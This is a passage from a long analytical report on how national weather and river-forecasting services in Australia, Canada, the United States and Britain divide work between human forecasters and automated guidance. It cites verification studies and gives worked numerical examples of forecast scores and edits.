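| Ordinary temperatures | Northern Territory, dry season 2016 | Edits made forecasts worse; leaving them out gained more than one lead day at short range | Mostly dropped the edits |
| Extreme high temperatures | Whole country, summer 2019–20 | Edits gained about one lead day at short range | Forecasters kept adjusting extremes |
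| Chance of rain | Separate regions | Edits gained half to one lead day | Kept, as a standard correction |
| Wind in the south-west | Western Australia, winter 2023 | Edits gained one to two lead days at short range | Kept while the guidance was biased |
| Wind on high peaks | Mountain stations, summer 2017–18 | Edits beat the old guidance; new software beat the edits on days five to seven | Automated the edit |
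| Peak wind in each hour | Whole country, spring 2019 | New formula beat both forecasts on every day | Built the formula into AutoFcst and forecasters' tools |

The rain edit needs no special insight into the day's weather. AutoFcst's chances of rain were too low, so forecasters used past results to choose a rule for raising them in each region. For example, if rain fell on half of the days with a 40 per cent forecast, a rule might raise 40 to 50 and leave 0 and 100 unchanged. A forecast of 70, halfway between 40 and 100, would then become 75, halfway between 50 and 100. For the days with a 40 per cent forecast, the change to 50 lowers the Brier score from 0.26 to 0.25.

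This result doesn't contradict Mass's prediction that people would struggle to improve calibrated probabilities, because AutoFcst's probabilities were not properly calibrated. A formula could make the same correction without a forecaster. Forecasters also wouldn't need to correct the winds in Western Australia once the Bureau repairs the data behind them. A good verification system should therefore eventually make most of the helpful edits unnecessary.

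In the summer of 2019–20, forecasters predicted extreme heat better than the blend of models did, and their advantage was statistically significant for the first three days of the forecast. This supports their earlier objection that a blend averages out the events people care most about, although Just and Foley were right to reply that a blend will show a dangerous event if the models agree on it.

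Fire danger gave a similar result. Loveday, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Using verification to inform the automation of fire danger forecasts*, compared forecasts by relative economic value, which measures how much a forecast saves a particular user. It is

value = (cost without a forecast − cost with this forecast) / (cost without a forecast − cost with a perfect forecast).

Without a forecast, the user's cost is that of always protecting or never protecting, whichever is cheaper. A value of 1 means the forecast is perfect, and a value of 0 means it saves the user nothing. In an invented 100-day season, 10 days are dangerous and protection costs $1,000 a day. A cautious forecast warns on 20 days, including eight of the dangerous ones, while a sparing forecast warns on seven days, including five of the dangerous ones.

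| Loss on each unprotected dangerous day | Cost without a forecast | Cost with a perfect forecast | Value of cautious forecast | Value of sparing forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| $2,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | −0.40 | 0.30 |

The cautious forecast is better for the first user and worse than useless for the second, so a service must consider who will use the forecasts when choosing between them. In the Australian results, the official forecasts were generally more valuable for predicting whether fire danger would cross a warning level. The automated ones did well on much milder days, when land managers might want to know if they could safely burn off vegetation. Loveday and colleagues concluded that the automated forecasts, as they stood, would be a poor basis for a fire ban.

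But forecasters were trying to predict the day's highest fire danger, while the software predicted the danger on the hour. Some of their advantage may therefore have come from predicting the more relevant measure. Calibrating the software to the daily peak would have tested the forecasters' judgement more fairly.

### Automated by default, but not always over the loop

The scores gave managers enough confidence to extend the New South Wales method. Foley and colleagues found the case for relying on automation particularly strong for the later days of the forecast. In 2018 and 2019 the Bureau made FirstCutForecast the standard starting point for days three to seven across the country. Forecasters followed the rules for intervening described earlier, and the Bureau called this the Optimised Forecast Process. By the end of 2019 the seven centres were running the program about as often as New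 South Wales. This comparison is based on how many times forecasters ran the program and doesn't show how many days of the forecast they used it for.

The Bureau left the forecasts for today, tomorrow and the day after to forecasters' judgement. Sturrock and Griffiths also describe forecasters loading the automated grids and going through the rules before publishing. So for days three to seven the software produced the forecast by default, but a forecaster still had to publish it. In this report's terms, the Bureau was forecasting by exception with the forecaster in the loop. This made forecasts more consistent and saved editing time, but a forecaster who was busy elsewhere could still delay a good forecast.

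Just and Foley report that some forecasters felt "automated out of a job", because shaping the forecast was what had drawn them to meteorology. They also admit that forecasters were less engaged because managers had led the change and staff had contributed less to its design. The Canadian forums consulted far more of the workforce, but only after managers had decided on the restructuring.

### Dividing work by weather or by results

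A weather service can apply Canada's rule on the first day of a new system, before anybody has collected scores. The rule also focuses forecasters on rare and dangerous weather, where there may never be enough past cases to measure their skill. But it assumes forecasters add little to routine forecasts and a lot in dangerous weather, and the second assumption does not always hold. It also gives forecasters no reason to look for recurring errors on ordinary days. If they followed the rule strictly, they would leave the automated wind forecast for a mountain peak too low until the weather became dangerous.

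Australia's approach finds such errors and shows when forecasters are wasting their time. But it takes years of work, and its findings can change with every new version of the guidance or with feedback to forecasters. Jive had also mainly covered ordinary public forecasts and had barely begun to score warnings by 2024, so the Australian method offered the least evidence about the work Canada had reserved for people.

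The two rules overlap in practice. Australian forecasters must also consider how much a change matters to the community, so their rule takes high-impact weather into account too. Canada also had some measurements, such as Purcell and Carlsen's test in Winnipeg, where a crude program improved the automated forecast more than a skilled forecaster did. More tests like that would have helped Canada check its assumption about routine weather. Australia needed a rule for events that are too rare to score.

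### The two services in 2025 and 2026

Australia's Bureau of Meteorology has moved further towards a single national operation. In 2020 it planned to replace its regional grid editors with a single national one by the end of 2021, so that forecasters could edit the forecast for a storm on both sides of a state border. Its *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) describes a National Production Services programme that produces forecasts and warnings around the clock. In October 2025 the Bureau announced that it updated routine public forecasts four times a day, with extra updates in severe weather, and was aligning the update times nationwide (*Weather forecast update times align nationwide*).

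Centralising raised the same worry in Australia as in Canada. At a Senate hearing, Senator Anne Urquhart asked whether someone in Melbourne "monitoring half the country" would notice a local frost in Western Australia, according to the news article *BOM responds to forecast concerns*. The Bureau's director replied that local experts would see every local forecast before publication.

If forecasters do check every forecast, they are still in the loop, however rarely they change one. The Bureau of Meteorology's *Artificial intelligence (AI) transparency statement* (March 2026) is less definite. It says that machine learning helps to calibrate, verify and automate forecasts and that staff provide quality control "as appropriate", which could describe either role. The Bureau was researching neural networks but not yet using them to produce its weather forecasts.

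That spring, Canada began using the hybrid machine-learning system described earlier. Its meteorologists can judge the results before or after a routine forecast goes out. The new model gives Canada a reason to start scoring edits, as Australia does, because edits that improved the old model's forecasts may make the new model's worse.

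## How far have the American and British services moved from editing to supervising?

For the contiguous United States, software now makes nearly all of the National Weather Service's gridded forecast for days four to seven, and a national centre edits it lightly. Local offices still edit the first three days. The move to automation took the service about fifteen years and began when forecasters stopped redrawing model output and started choosing between models. Britain's Met Office already corrected model fields before making forecasts from them, so it had less grid editing to give up. But its forecasters still write hundreds of texts by hand.

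### Choosing models instead of redrawing them

Around 2011, Novak and colleagues described forecasters at their national centre, now the Weather Prediction Center, as moving from "editing" the models to "managing" them. From 10.30 to 19.30 UTC, two people staffed the desk for the later days of the forecast. One handled temperature, rain, cloud and humidity, while the other handled pressure, fronts and wind, and wrote a discussion explaining the forecast.

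The forecasters first compared the models, including 93 ensemble runs. They then picked the ones they trusted for that week's weather and gave each a weight, and software averaged them into a first guess. In the third step, post-processing, software corrected the models using their errors over the previous 50 days and added detail finer than the models' grids.

Suppose that for day five the American model gives a town a high of 60°F, the Canadian model 63°F and the European model 66°F. With weights of 20, 30 and 50 per cent, the first guess is 63.9°F. The forecaster then decides that the American model brings a cold front through too early, drops it, and gives the Canadian model 40 per cent of the weight and the European 60. The first guess rises to 64.8°F. Someone editing grids would have to raise the temperature by hand, then delay the wind shift and the rain to match. Changing the weights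 adjusts temperature, wind and rain across the whole map and keeps them roughly consistent with one another.

But weighting can't produce a forecast outside the range of the models. No weighting of 60, 63 and 66 gives 58, so if every model misses the sea fog off the coastal town, a forecaster still has to edit the forecast.

The centre's forecasters were still working this way in late 2025. On 13 October, the Weather Prediction Center's *Extended Forecast Discussion* (2025) noted that the American model and its ensemble were moving weather systems about 12 hours faster than ECMWF's conventional and machine-learning models. The forecaster considered that gap normal for a forecast so far ahead and blended several models and ensembles for the first few days. The next day's discussion described only minor differences for days three and four, so the forecaster averaged single runs of the European,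 British, Canadian and American models. From day five the models disagreed more, mostly about a storm system heading for British Columbia and the Pacific Northwest.

### How the National Blend works

The National Blend of Models automates most of these choices. Some local forecasters were already using blends, and the relief act that followed Hurricane Sandy helped pay for a national one. It updates every hour and forecasts up to 11 days ahead. *An Overview of the National Blend of Models (NBM)* (Manikin and Rudack, 2026) explains that the blend's method depends on whether the service has a reliable map of the weather that actually occurred.

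For temperature, wind speed and cloud cover, the software tracks each model's errors, generally over the past 60 to 120 days, and corrects the new forecast for them. It then gives more weight to the models that have recently done best for each element at each forecast range. A model can therefore have a large weight in tomorrow's temperature forecast and a small one in Friday's wind forecast, and the weights change with every run.

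One of the corrections, quantile mapping, allows for models whose errors differ between light and strong winds. Suppose a model predicts a wind of 11.2 metres per second, which is stronger than 90 per cent of the winds it usually predicts at that location. The software replaces the prediction with the wind speed that is stronger than 90 per cent of those in the observed record. In Manikin and Rudack's example, 11.2 becomes 12.47.

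The service has no such map for visibility or the chance of precipitation. For these elements, and for snow accumulation, a group of forecasters and researchers decided how much weight to give each model, and those weights stay the same from run to run. Manikin and Rudack call the decisions "very subjective" and say that their team is trying to base them on performance. These forecasts still depend on human judgement, but people exercised it once, in advance, for the whole country.

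Forecasters who supervise the Blend need to know how it fails. For example, if the models ran 4°F too cool in early spring and then forecast 97°F for the first heatwave of the year, the Blend will raise that to 101°F, even though 97°F may have been right. The Blend also copies odd features from the maps used to correct it. At weather stations, it corrects to the station's own reading instead, which can leave a small bullseye on the map.

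The Blend's single-value forecasts have also contradicted its probabilities. In one case it predicted more than 6 inches of rain over sizeable areas, and more than 10 in places, while giving every point less than a 50 per cent chance of exceeding 5 inches. In a snowstorm, the single-value forecast, which is the official starting point, was higher than the Blend's own 99th percentile at 777 of 8,309 sites. This means that at about 9 per cent of sites, the Blend's probabilities gave the forecast amount less than a 1 per cent chance of being exceeded.

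Version 5.0 mostly takes its single value from the range of probabilities, and no site had the problem in that snowstorm. It also adds machine-learning models from ECMWF and the United States, and wind data from the National Hurricane Center. The previous version's 33-hour forecast for Hurricane Melissa had shown no winds as strong as 40 knots. The upgrade also added probabilities for elements that previously had only a single value, according to the Meteorological Development Laboratory's *National Blend of Models (NBM) Upgraded to Version 5.0* (2026).

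### Mass's case against routine editing, and the replies

By 2018 the Blend was matching or beating forecasters on average scores, and Mass thought most grid editing had become a waste of their time. He granted that it had made more sense twenty years earlier, when models were coarse and forecasters could add local detail, but the models now included that detail. Editing also refines a single forecast rather than the many in an ensemble. On the old schedule of 306 grids per forecast, editing all 50 members of the European ensemble would mean editing 15,300 grids.

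Mass wanted forecasters to supervise the automated forecast and alter it on the rare occasions when it was failing. They would use the time saved to predict the weather over the next few hours, do local research, tell developers where the software went wrong, and help communities prepare for extreme weather. Fires in California's wine country killed 44 people in October 2017. Mass argued that the weather behind them was highly predictable and that better communication could prevent such deaths.

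Readers who knew the job replied under the post. One objected that Mass had compared only temperature and precipitation forecasts, and feared that managers and politicians would use the result to dismiss human forecasting of hurricanes and tornadoes too. This reader agreed that editing temperature forecasts for day four was futile. Another expected supervisors to become complacent and recognise a failing forecast too late.

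A third reply was that the time may not be wasted. An office needs enough people to cope with emergencies, and on fair days they make forecasts "just for something to do". If those people are on duty anyway, editing only takes time from whatever else they would have done. That might be very little, or it might be the training and research that forecasters say they never have time for.

A university teacher gave rough figures from a contest in which students forecast the weather for Des Moines, Iowa, and a second city that changed each term. An average of 45 per cent of the students had beaten the National Weather Service over five years, and closer to 60 per cent in the latest five semesters. The teacher thought this was because students could concentrate on two cities while the professionals had many other duties. That supports Mass's complaint about workload, but it also raises a problem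 for Mass's remedy, because briefings and research would distract forecasters from the forecast too, unless the software can handle it.

### What the rules now allow

Under the National Weather Service's *National Digital Forecast Database and Local Database Description and Specifications* (2023), local offices should update their grids at least once a day to add the new seventh day. They should also update them whenever the grids no longer represent current or expected weather, especially when that weather is dangerous. Work on the grids must not interfere with warnings. Offices may set their own, more specific criteria for when to update.

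In April 2025 the service and its employees' union agreed on a policy for every local office in the contiguous states. The union told its members that the Blend was now the starting point for the whole forecast, from today to day seven (NWSEO, 2025). Offices kept the right to edit the grids and to use their own tools for local problems such as snow downwind of the Great Lakes. So forecasters should no longer start from the previous shift's grids, as many did in 2004.

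Since then the service has relieved local offices of most work on the later days of the forecast. Manikin and Rudack report that the Blend now serves as the forecast for days four to seven, with "only minor edits" by the Weather Prediction Center in consultation with local offices. Alaska was due to follow. Those four days accounted for 120 of the 306 grids on the 2004 schedule, so the change removes about two-fifths of the grids each office once had to fill. Local forecasters still edit the first three days, but the service plans to pursue a national process for those days too.

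Some offices are also editing the first hours less often. Main's *Changes to NWS Operations for 2026* describes the change at the Albany office in New York state. Forecasters there used to update the forecast every four hours, covering roughly the next 12 hours. Now they update it only if it is "significantly off-track". This is forecasting by exception, although the forecasters have to judge what counts as significant.

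How often forecasters use the freedom to edit is less clear. Manikin and Rudack call the edits "minor" but don't count them, so forecasters could be changing one grid in ten or one in a hundred. The service could find out by subtracting the Blend, which it has archived since May 2020, from the official grids. The differences would show where forecasters changed the Blend, by how much, and in what weather.

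The rules also make some edits harder. The maximum temperature should not differ by more than 5°F across the border between two offices, or 7°F in hilly country. Suppose the coastal town lies on such a border. If one office lowers the high from 81°F to 73°F because of fog and its neighbour leaves it at 81°F, the forecasts differ by 8°F, and the first forecaster has to persuade the second or compromise. Under the instruction, offices should not sacrifice accuracy to meet these limits, but a busy forecaster may decide that a small correction isn't worth the conversation.

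A local forecaster is still in the loop for the first three days. If an office falls behind, the database fills missing points from the Blend, so the map no longer has the gaps that Ruth complained of. But if the office leaves an old grid in place, the software warns the forecaster and publishes the old grid anyway. In an over-the-loop system, the newest automated forecast would replace it.

Staff shortages make these changes harder to judge. The union signed a second agreement in April 2025 that let short-staffed neighbouring offices share work, with as few as six shifts a day across the whole group. E&E News' *National Weather Service in ‘transition’ as hurricane season begins* reports that cuts in 2025 had removed more than 600 employees and that the service was hiring hundreds of people while reorganising. Alan Gerard, a meteorologist who had retired after 35 years at its parent agency,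 worried about the speed of the changes. A service short of people has a reason to edit less regardless of forecast scores, so its new rules are weak evidence that supervision makes better forecasts.

### The New York blizzard of December 2010

Novak and colleagues expected forecasters to use the time saved on editing for a second change in their job, from making forecasts to providing decision support. Demand for that support was already growing. In 2008 the service's director, Jack Hayes, said that decision makers wanted direct contact with forecasters more than at any time in the service's nearly 140-year history.

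A storm that hit New York City on Sunday 26 December 2010 shows what such contact could add. Three and four days before it hit, the models' forecasts of its track changed from run to run. Forecasters then quickly became more certain.

| Time before the storm | Chance of a blizzard in New York City | Official notice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | About 5% | |
| 2 days | About 45% | |
| 1½ days | About 60% | Winter storm watch, meaning "possible" |
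| 1 day | About 85% | Winter storm warning, meaning "imminent" |

Warnings came 12 to 24 hours ahead, and Novak and colleagues report that forecasters had made special efforts to explain how uncertain the storm's track was. But the city did not have the certainty it needed before Christmas Day. It declared no snow emergency, traffic became gridlocked, and its response came under scrutiny. Airlines, which had the same forecast and were used to acting at short notice, cancelled thousands of flights and had fully recovered within three or four days.

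The difference lay in how much notice each user needed and how sure each had to be. Suppose that calling in snow crews over Christmas costs a city $2 million and prevents $10 million of losses if the blizzard comes. On average, preparing saves money whenever the chance of a blizzard is above 20 per cent (2 ÷ 10), so the city should act two days ahead, when the chance is 45 per cent. If its crews need 36 hours to get ready and it waits for the official warning, it will act too late, even though the warning was correct.

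Editing the grids could not have solved this, because nobody could have known two days ahead which way the storm would go. A forecaster who knew the city's deadline and its threshold could have told officials on Christmas Eve that the time to decide had come. Novak and colleagues asked whether forecasters knew either the deadlines or the thresholds of the people they served. Even with such a warning, the city might not have listened. Officials who spend $2 million on a 45 per cent chance will be wrong more often than right, and the public may not forgive them.

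Decision support has since become part of the service's official purpose. Jordan (2026), testifying to a House subcommittee on behalf of the service's parent agency, listed it beside forecasts and warnings. Graham (2026), the service's director, said it had recently issued a record 35,610 "spot" forecasts, which forecasters prepare for a particular place such as a wildfire. He also listed as an accomplishment the face-to-face advice forecasters gave during a Mayday at Charlotte's airport, when 154 lives were at stake. These examples show that people use the advice, but it is much harder to measure what would have happened without it.

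### Skills for a different job

The fullest account of what this work requires is the 2022 review by Stuart and colleagues, which drew on four webinars and four panel discussions in 2019 and 2020. They suggested that decision support may become forecasters' most important role. It requires forecasters to understand how people make decisions and to explain the weather to very different audiences. They also wanted forecasters to learn programming, statistics and how machine learning works, and to do enough research to recognise when an automated tool needs correcting. They called for new federal job requirements for meteorologists to replace the existing ones, which were by then 30 years old.

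They illustrated the work with a briefing that the Albany office gave before a snowstorm in December 2019. It showed the most likely snowfall along with the 10th percentile, labelled "expect at least this much", and the 90th, labelled "worst case scenario". If a town's low, most likely and high figures were 4, 10 and 18 inches, it had a one-in-ten chance of getting less than 4 inches and the same chance of getting more than 18. If the probabilities are right, one storm in ten will exceed its "worst case", and somebody who understands percentiles has to explain that to the road crews.

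Stuart and colleagues considered a future, some decades away, in which people only develop software, check its results and deal with users. Most of the group expected forecasters to stay more involved. They also rejected the idea that more automation means fewer staff, because someone has to build, use and repair the technology. That argument is reasonable for the profession as a whole, but less reassuring for local forecasters, because the new jobs may go to programmers in another city.

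Many forecasters fear that colleagues who only brief others will stop understanding the weather. One person who replied to Mass blamed both forecasters who repeat model output uncritically and managers who assign so many duties that nobody has time for analysis. Stuart and colleagues shared the concern and wanted forecasters to keep examining satellite pictures, radar and balloon soundings to find where a model has started from a poor estimate of the atmosphere.

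A good briefing depends on the forecaster having studied the weather. On Christmas Eve 2010, an emergency manager might have asked why the chance of a blizzard had jumped from 5 per cent to 45 in a day, and what would push it higher. A forecaster who had followed the storm could have explained what to watch for overnight, while one who had only read the guidance could have done little more than repeat the number. Such questions give forecasters a reason to keep studying the weather. Albany's new procedures direct forecasters' attention to explaining the range of possible outcomes. Unless offices also set aside part of the shift for analysis, briefings could leave too little time for it, just as grid editing did.

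Moving days four to seven of the forecast to a national centre adds to the risk. The 2010 storm first appeared in the forecast at that range, and a local forecaster who edits those days has to think about such a storm early. Consulting the national centre can serve the same purpose if the local forecaster forms an opinion first.

### Britain's Met Office

In the early 2000s British forecasters already intervened earlier in the process than Americans did, by altering the model fields themselves. If a forecaster moved a depression 50 miles north, every forecast made from those fields would reflect the new position, so nobody had to edit each town's forecast separately. The method suits a few experts working for the whole country.

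The Met Office still has such a group, called the Expert Weather Hub. Its experienced meteorologists advise on "key updates to model outputs" and on how to refine forecasts. Their work is closer to what the American national centre does for days four to seven than to what a local office does for the first three. Other Met Office meteorologists do what Americans would call decision support, working alongside air traffic controllers, the managers of England's main roads and the armed forces.

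People still draft all of the Met Office's nearly 300 text products, according to Bell in *The Met Office just taught AI to watch weather data*. American offices automated most of their routine text twenty years ago and kept people working on the grids. The Met Office has now tested whether an experimental AI system can turn weather data into the Shipping Forecast, its bulletin for mariners.

Steve Ramsdale, a senior operational meteorologist at the Met Office, has proposed that software could highlight possible hazards so that meteorologists can concentrate on those instead of on generating products. *Towards a Future Forecast Process*, his abstract for a 2024 conference, describes research towards this that applies machine learning to weather data and an archive of past severe-weather warnings. He considered human intervention and intuition vital to good decisions because the forecast data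 are imperfect.

Ramsdale (2026) returns to the relationship between people and AI in a Met Office article titled *Beyond the forecast: why human expertise still matters in the age of AI*. His employer agrees, at least in public. In *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts*, the Met Office promises that expert meteorologists will continue to fine-tune the details of forecasts and reports that staff are taking data science courses.

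The 2024 proposal would help with the main weakness of supervision, which is that a person watching a whole country may not look in the right place. But software that learns from past warnings also learns the habits of the forecasters who issued them. If they tended to overlook a certain kind of local flood, the archive would contain few warnings for it, and the software would seldom highlight it. The Met Office would need to test the system on damaging weather that nobody had warned about.

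## Does the answer change for thunderstorms, warnings and floods?

Forecasters can supervise automated temperature forecasts fairly safely, because they usually have hours to correct an error and most errors do little harm. But a severe thunderstorm can form and do its damage within an hour, and a missed tornado or flash flood can kill people. The worst events are also so rare that neither software nor forecasters have many past cases to learn from. Some of the most useful information comes from outside the model, such as a phone call from a dam operator or a faint line on a radar screen.

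Forecasters can add information the model lacks, but waiting for them can delay an urgent warning. Suppose software detects a dangerous storm 15 minutes before it reaches a town. If a forecaster takes three minutes to check and release the warning, residents get 12 minutes' notice instead of 15. The same delay would make no difference to a forecast of tomorrow's temperature.

### Storm forecasting at the Sydney Olympics

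From September to November 2000, a period that included the Olympic Games, severe-weather forecasters in Sydney worked with nine automated systems for nowcasting, or forecasting the next few hours. Researchers from several countries ran the systems alongside the forecasters. Many of the systems found storms on radar and projected them forward along their recent paths, a method that can't predict storms that haven't formed.

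The Auto-Nowcaster, which forecasters later used in Fort Worth, could also predict new storms from boundaries, the lines where surface winds converge. In Sydney, experts found these lines from Doppler radar wind measurements and entered them by hand in real time, according to *Verification of Nowcasts from the WWRP Sydney 2000 Forecast Demonstration Project* (Ebert, Wilson and colleagues, 2004).

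*Sydney 2000 Forecast Demonstration Project* (Wilson, Ebert and colleagues, 2004) compared five of the systems on six of the most significant storm cases. Systems that only moved existing storms forward often had very little skill, even 30 to 60 minutes ahead. Including the boundaries made the forecasts significantly more accurate in several cases. David Sills wrote in the CMOS Bulletin that the Auto-Nowcaster's relative success depended on a person's ability to analyse and enter them.

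Six cases is a small sample, and a forecaster on an ordinary shift might draw the boundaries less well than the experts did. The benefit also came from knowing where the boundaries were, so software that found the same ones would have improved the forecasts as much.

Forecasters had less success when they altered the systems' output. On five days they issued 23 nowcasts with an editing tool that let them delete storms or change their tracks. They deleted about two-thirds of the storms as unimportant or wrong, and the average position error fell markedly for moderate and intense storms. But Ebert and colleagues scored only the storms that remained. If three storms have position errors of 10, 12 and 38 km, deleting the third lowers the average from 20 km to 11 km without improving the forecast for the other two. Removing a false storm helps users, but it takes a different skill from predicting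 where a real one will go.

The forecasters changed the speed or direction of 4 per cent of the remaining tracks. The edited tracks had errors 20 per cent larger, on average, than the unedited ones. Ebert and colleagues suggested leaving the automated tracks of intense storms unchanged. The evidence for this is weak, because forecasters made very few such edits and may have picked the storms that were hardest to predict.

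The software also had problems. On 3 November a severe storm produced three tornadoes and hail as big as golf balls. One system gave a 100 per cent chance of hail about 15 minutes before the first report of it. The software calculated the hail sizes correctly, but a coding error put the wrong ones on the forecasters' text display. Someone supervising the system from that display would have judged it by the wrong sizes.

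### Drawing a front for the computer

*A Forecaster-Computer Interactive Capability of the NCAR Auto-Nowcaster System*, by Roberts, Saxen and colleagues, describes how a forecaster changed an automated storm forecast by adding a boundary. On 20 May 2003 a cold front was crossing Illinois, Indiana and Ohio. The Auto-Nowcaster's software searched data from four radars for boundaries but missed the front, which was too broad to show up clearly on any of them.

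The forecaster located the front from surface stations, model winds and radar-based wind analyses, and drew it at two times so the software could calculate its speed. The software then moved the line forward by itself and updated its position every six minutes. About an hour later the forecaster checked the front and saw no need to redraw it. After another hour, storms had begun to grow along parts of it, so the forecaster corrected its position and told the system to give that area more weight.

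The next forecast would mostly have moved the existing storms forward, but because of the front, the system also marked a zone where new storms should form within an hour. A new line of storms did form there.

Drawing a boundary took a few minutes at most, and forecasters seldom had to do it more than once every hour or two. Because a new forecast comes out every six minutes, one boundary entered every two hours can improve 20 successive forecasts. A forecaster who edited the finished forecasts would have to start again with each new one.

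The Fort Worth trial tested this method in daily operations from 2005 to 2010. Researchers scored the Auto-Nowcaster's forecasts with and without the forecasters' boundaries, so the two sets differed only in the human contribution. *Impacts of forecaster involvement on convective storm initiation and evolution nowcasting* reports that forecasters' involvement raised the probability of detection by 20 to 60 per cent and barely changed the false-alarm ratio. The critical success index rose from 0.15–0.25 to 0.2–0.4.

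An unchanged false-alarm ratio can still mean more false alarms, because it is a share of the storms predicted. These invented figures show how:

| | Software alone | With forecaster's boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Storms that occurred | 60 | 60 |
| Storms predicted | 60 | 120 |
| Correct predictions | 20 | 40 |
| False alarms | 40 | 80 |
| Probability of detection | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| False-alarm ratio | 0.67 | 0.67 |
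| Critical success index | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Bias (storms predicted ÷ storms that occurred) | 1.0 | 2.0 |

With forecasters involved, the bias in the real trial rose from 0.8–1.0 to 1.0–3.0, so the system sometimes predicted up to three times as much storm activity as occurred. The forecasts went to meteorologists who advise air traffic controllers. Whether the extra detections were worth the extra false alarms would depend on the cost of rerouting aircraft unnecessarily.

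The researchers focused on areas that contained boundaries, where forecasters had the best chance to help, so the average gain over the whole region may have been smaller. Even so, this is stronger evidence for human involvement than most comparisons of official and automated forecasts, which can't separate the forecaster's contribution from the model's. It specifically supports having forecasters add what the software has missed, in a system that issues forecasts on schedule whether or not anyone has drawn a new boundary.

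### Who should issue a storm warning?

American forecasters decide whether to issue tornado and severe-thunderstorm warnings, so if a forecaster misses a tornado, the public gets no warning.

In *Development of a human-machine mix for forecasting severe convective events*, Karstens, Correia and colleagues describe four years of experiments at NOAA's Hazardous Weather Testbed in Norman, Oklahoma, in which National Weather Service forecasters shared this work with software. The software outlined each storm as an "object" on the map and gave a first guess at the probability of a hazard such as a tornado, hail or damaging wind. Forecasters could use these objects at four levels of automation. For example, a forecaster might keep an automated outline but raise the tornado probability after a trained spotter reported a rotating cloud.

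Forecasters need this help more when there are more storms. Suppose ten storms each need a minute of attention after every radar scan, and a new scan arrives every five minutes. One forecaster then has ten minutes of work every five minutes. If the software handles seven ordinary storms, the forecaster has three minutes of work and two minutes to talk to emergency managers. But the forecaster still has to notice if one of those seven becomes dangerous, and people busy with other tasks are poor at catching errors in software they trust.

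The forecasters in Norman issued their warnings in time while also explaining how confident they were, which emergency managers considered necessary. They used the automated probabilities more each year as the software and guidance improved. This increase is a sign of trust, but doesn't by itself show that the warnings became more accurate. Karstens and colleagues found weaknesses in how the system calculated storms' movement, and concluded that forecasters would need better guidance and displays before they trusted the automation with more of the work.

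Sills's summer programme gave warning forecasters more human help by placing researchers in Canadian forecast offices. In Toronto, the researcher sat beside the severe-weather desk and mapped features such as lake-breeze fronts, which often set off storms near the Great Lakes. In threatening weather, the researcher updated the map as often as every hour. *The Research Support Desk (RSD) Initiative at Environment Canada*, by Sills and Taylor, reports anonymous surveys that about 20 forecasters answered each year. In 2004, 64 per cent thought the research desk led to better warnings, and in 2005, 88 per cent thought it improved forecasts or warnings.

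These are opinions about a helpful colleague, and in 2008 Sills and Taylor were still developing ways to measure the desk's effect on operations. But the arrangement does address a practical problem, since someone has to look for the boundaries and a forecaster busy issuing warnings may not have time.

### How river forecasters adjust a model

River forecasters often intervene in the calculation itself. A river model uses rainfall and snowmelt to track the water stored in the ground and the snowpack, called the model's "states", and to calculate how much will reach the river. In the United States, forecasters change states and other model settings by hand, according to *Challenges of Operational River Forecasting* (Pagano, Wood and colleagues, 2014). Pagano spent 16 months visiting river forecasters in 24 countries. In newer European systems, forecasters typically change the model's inputs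 or outputs and prefer to let software correct the states.

A simplified example shows why the states matter. Suppose the soil in a river basin can hold 100 mm of water, the model estimates it already holds 60 mm, and 50 mm of rain is on the way. The soil can absorb 40 mm, so 10 mm runs into the river. But for several days the river has been higher than the model predicted, and the forecaster suspects the soil is wetter than the model's estimate. If the forecaster raises the soil water from 60 mm to 80 mm, the predicted runoff rises from 10 mm to 30 mm. In a basin of 500 square kilometres, that is 15 million cubic metres of water instead of 5 million.

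Forecasters also have to judge whether the measurements are right. An ultrasonic gauge above a river may measure the top of a passing barge instead of the water. Readings from a genuine flash flood can look faulty, and simple checking software may delete them. A river below a dam may also rise suddenly when the operator releases water, even if no rain has fallen. Forecasters can telephone the operator, but a model that receives only weather data can't account for the release.

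This manual work has survived partly because one person can handle the amount of data involved. A typical river forecaster works through hundreds of observations for each forecast, while weather services feed tens of millions into their models every day. Many river models are also simple and have changed little since the 1970s, so experts still have plenty to correct. Pagano and colleagues add that American forecasters' reliance on manual correction has held back methods for automating it.

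Manual adjustment also makes ensembles hard to use. If the members differ only in their rainfall, the forecaster can correct the soil water once for all of them. But if each member starts with different soil conditions, or the forecaster corrects the calculation as it runs, an ensemble of 50 may need 50 sets of decisions.

Forecasters are even harder to include in hindcasts, which run today's forecasting system on past weather so that hydrologists can measure its errors and calibrate its probabilities. A forecaster would have to make every past decision again without knowing what the river did next. At 20 minutes per forecast, repeating 20 years of daily forecasts for one river would take about 2,400 hours, or 300 eight-hour shifts. For 50 rivers, it would take one forecaster nearly 70 years. Hydrologists can leave the forecaster out, but then they are testing a different system from the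 one the public relies on.

### The case for automating river forecasts

The over-the-loop streamflow project mentioned at the start of this report grew out of this problem. UCAR argued that many new datasets, models and techniques could improve river forecasts but are incompatible with in-the-loop forecasting. The project aimed to build a public testbed that would produce automated forecasts in real time, from days to seasons ahead. Its sponsors included the US Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation, which both manage dams.

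UCAR also acknowledged that hydrologists had little experience of how well the new methods work in practice. Its argument is therefore mainly that automation would make forecasts easier to repeat, test and improve. Automated forecasts may still be worse at first than the ones they replace.

In *Automation and human expertise in operational river forecasting*, Pagano, Pappenberger and colleagues (2016) noted that flash-flood forecasting was already more automated because it has to be fast, as were forecasts for longer periods, where the main task is to estimate uncertainty. They expected ordinary flood forecasts for the next few days to be harder to automate, because forecasters work closely with meteorologists and dam operators and because models represent human effects on rivers poorly.

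For floods, Pagano and colleagues assigned people the middle lead times and automation the shortest and longest, whereas in weather forecasting people usually keep the first few days and leave the later ones to software. They also warned that automation can make people behave worse and that forecasters may misjudge how good the guidance is. Hydrologists had hardly discussed these problems, although meteorologists had argued about them for decades.

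### The California and Nevada flood study

*The Value of Forecasters-in-the-Loop in Real-Time Flood Forecasting* (Tran, Xu and colleagues, April 2026) found that the California Nevada River Forecast Center, where forecasters adjust a conventional river model, did better at flood forecasting than machine-learning models. The comparison covered forecasts from 1 to 96 hours ahead at 50 locations in the two states from 2012 to 2022.

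The centre's forecasts were more accurate, both in general and for flood alerts. They were more accurate even when the machine-learning models received the weather that actually occurred, while the centre had to rely on biased weather forecasts. For example, the centre might have worked from a forecast of 60 mm of rain while the models were given the 100 mm that fell. The centre's accuracy also declined less as it forecast further ahead.

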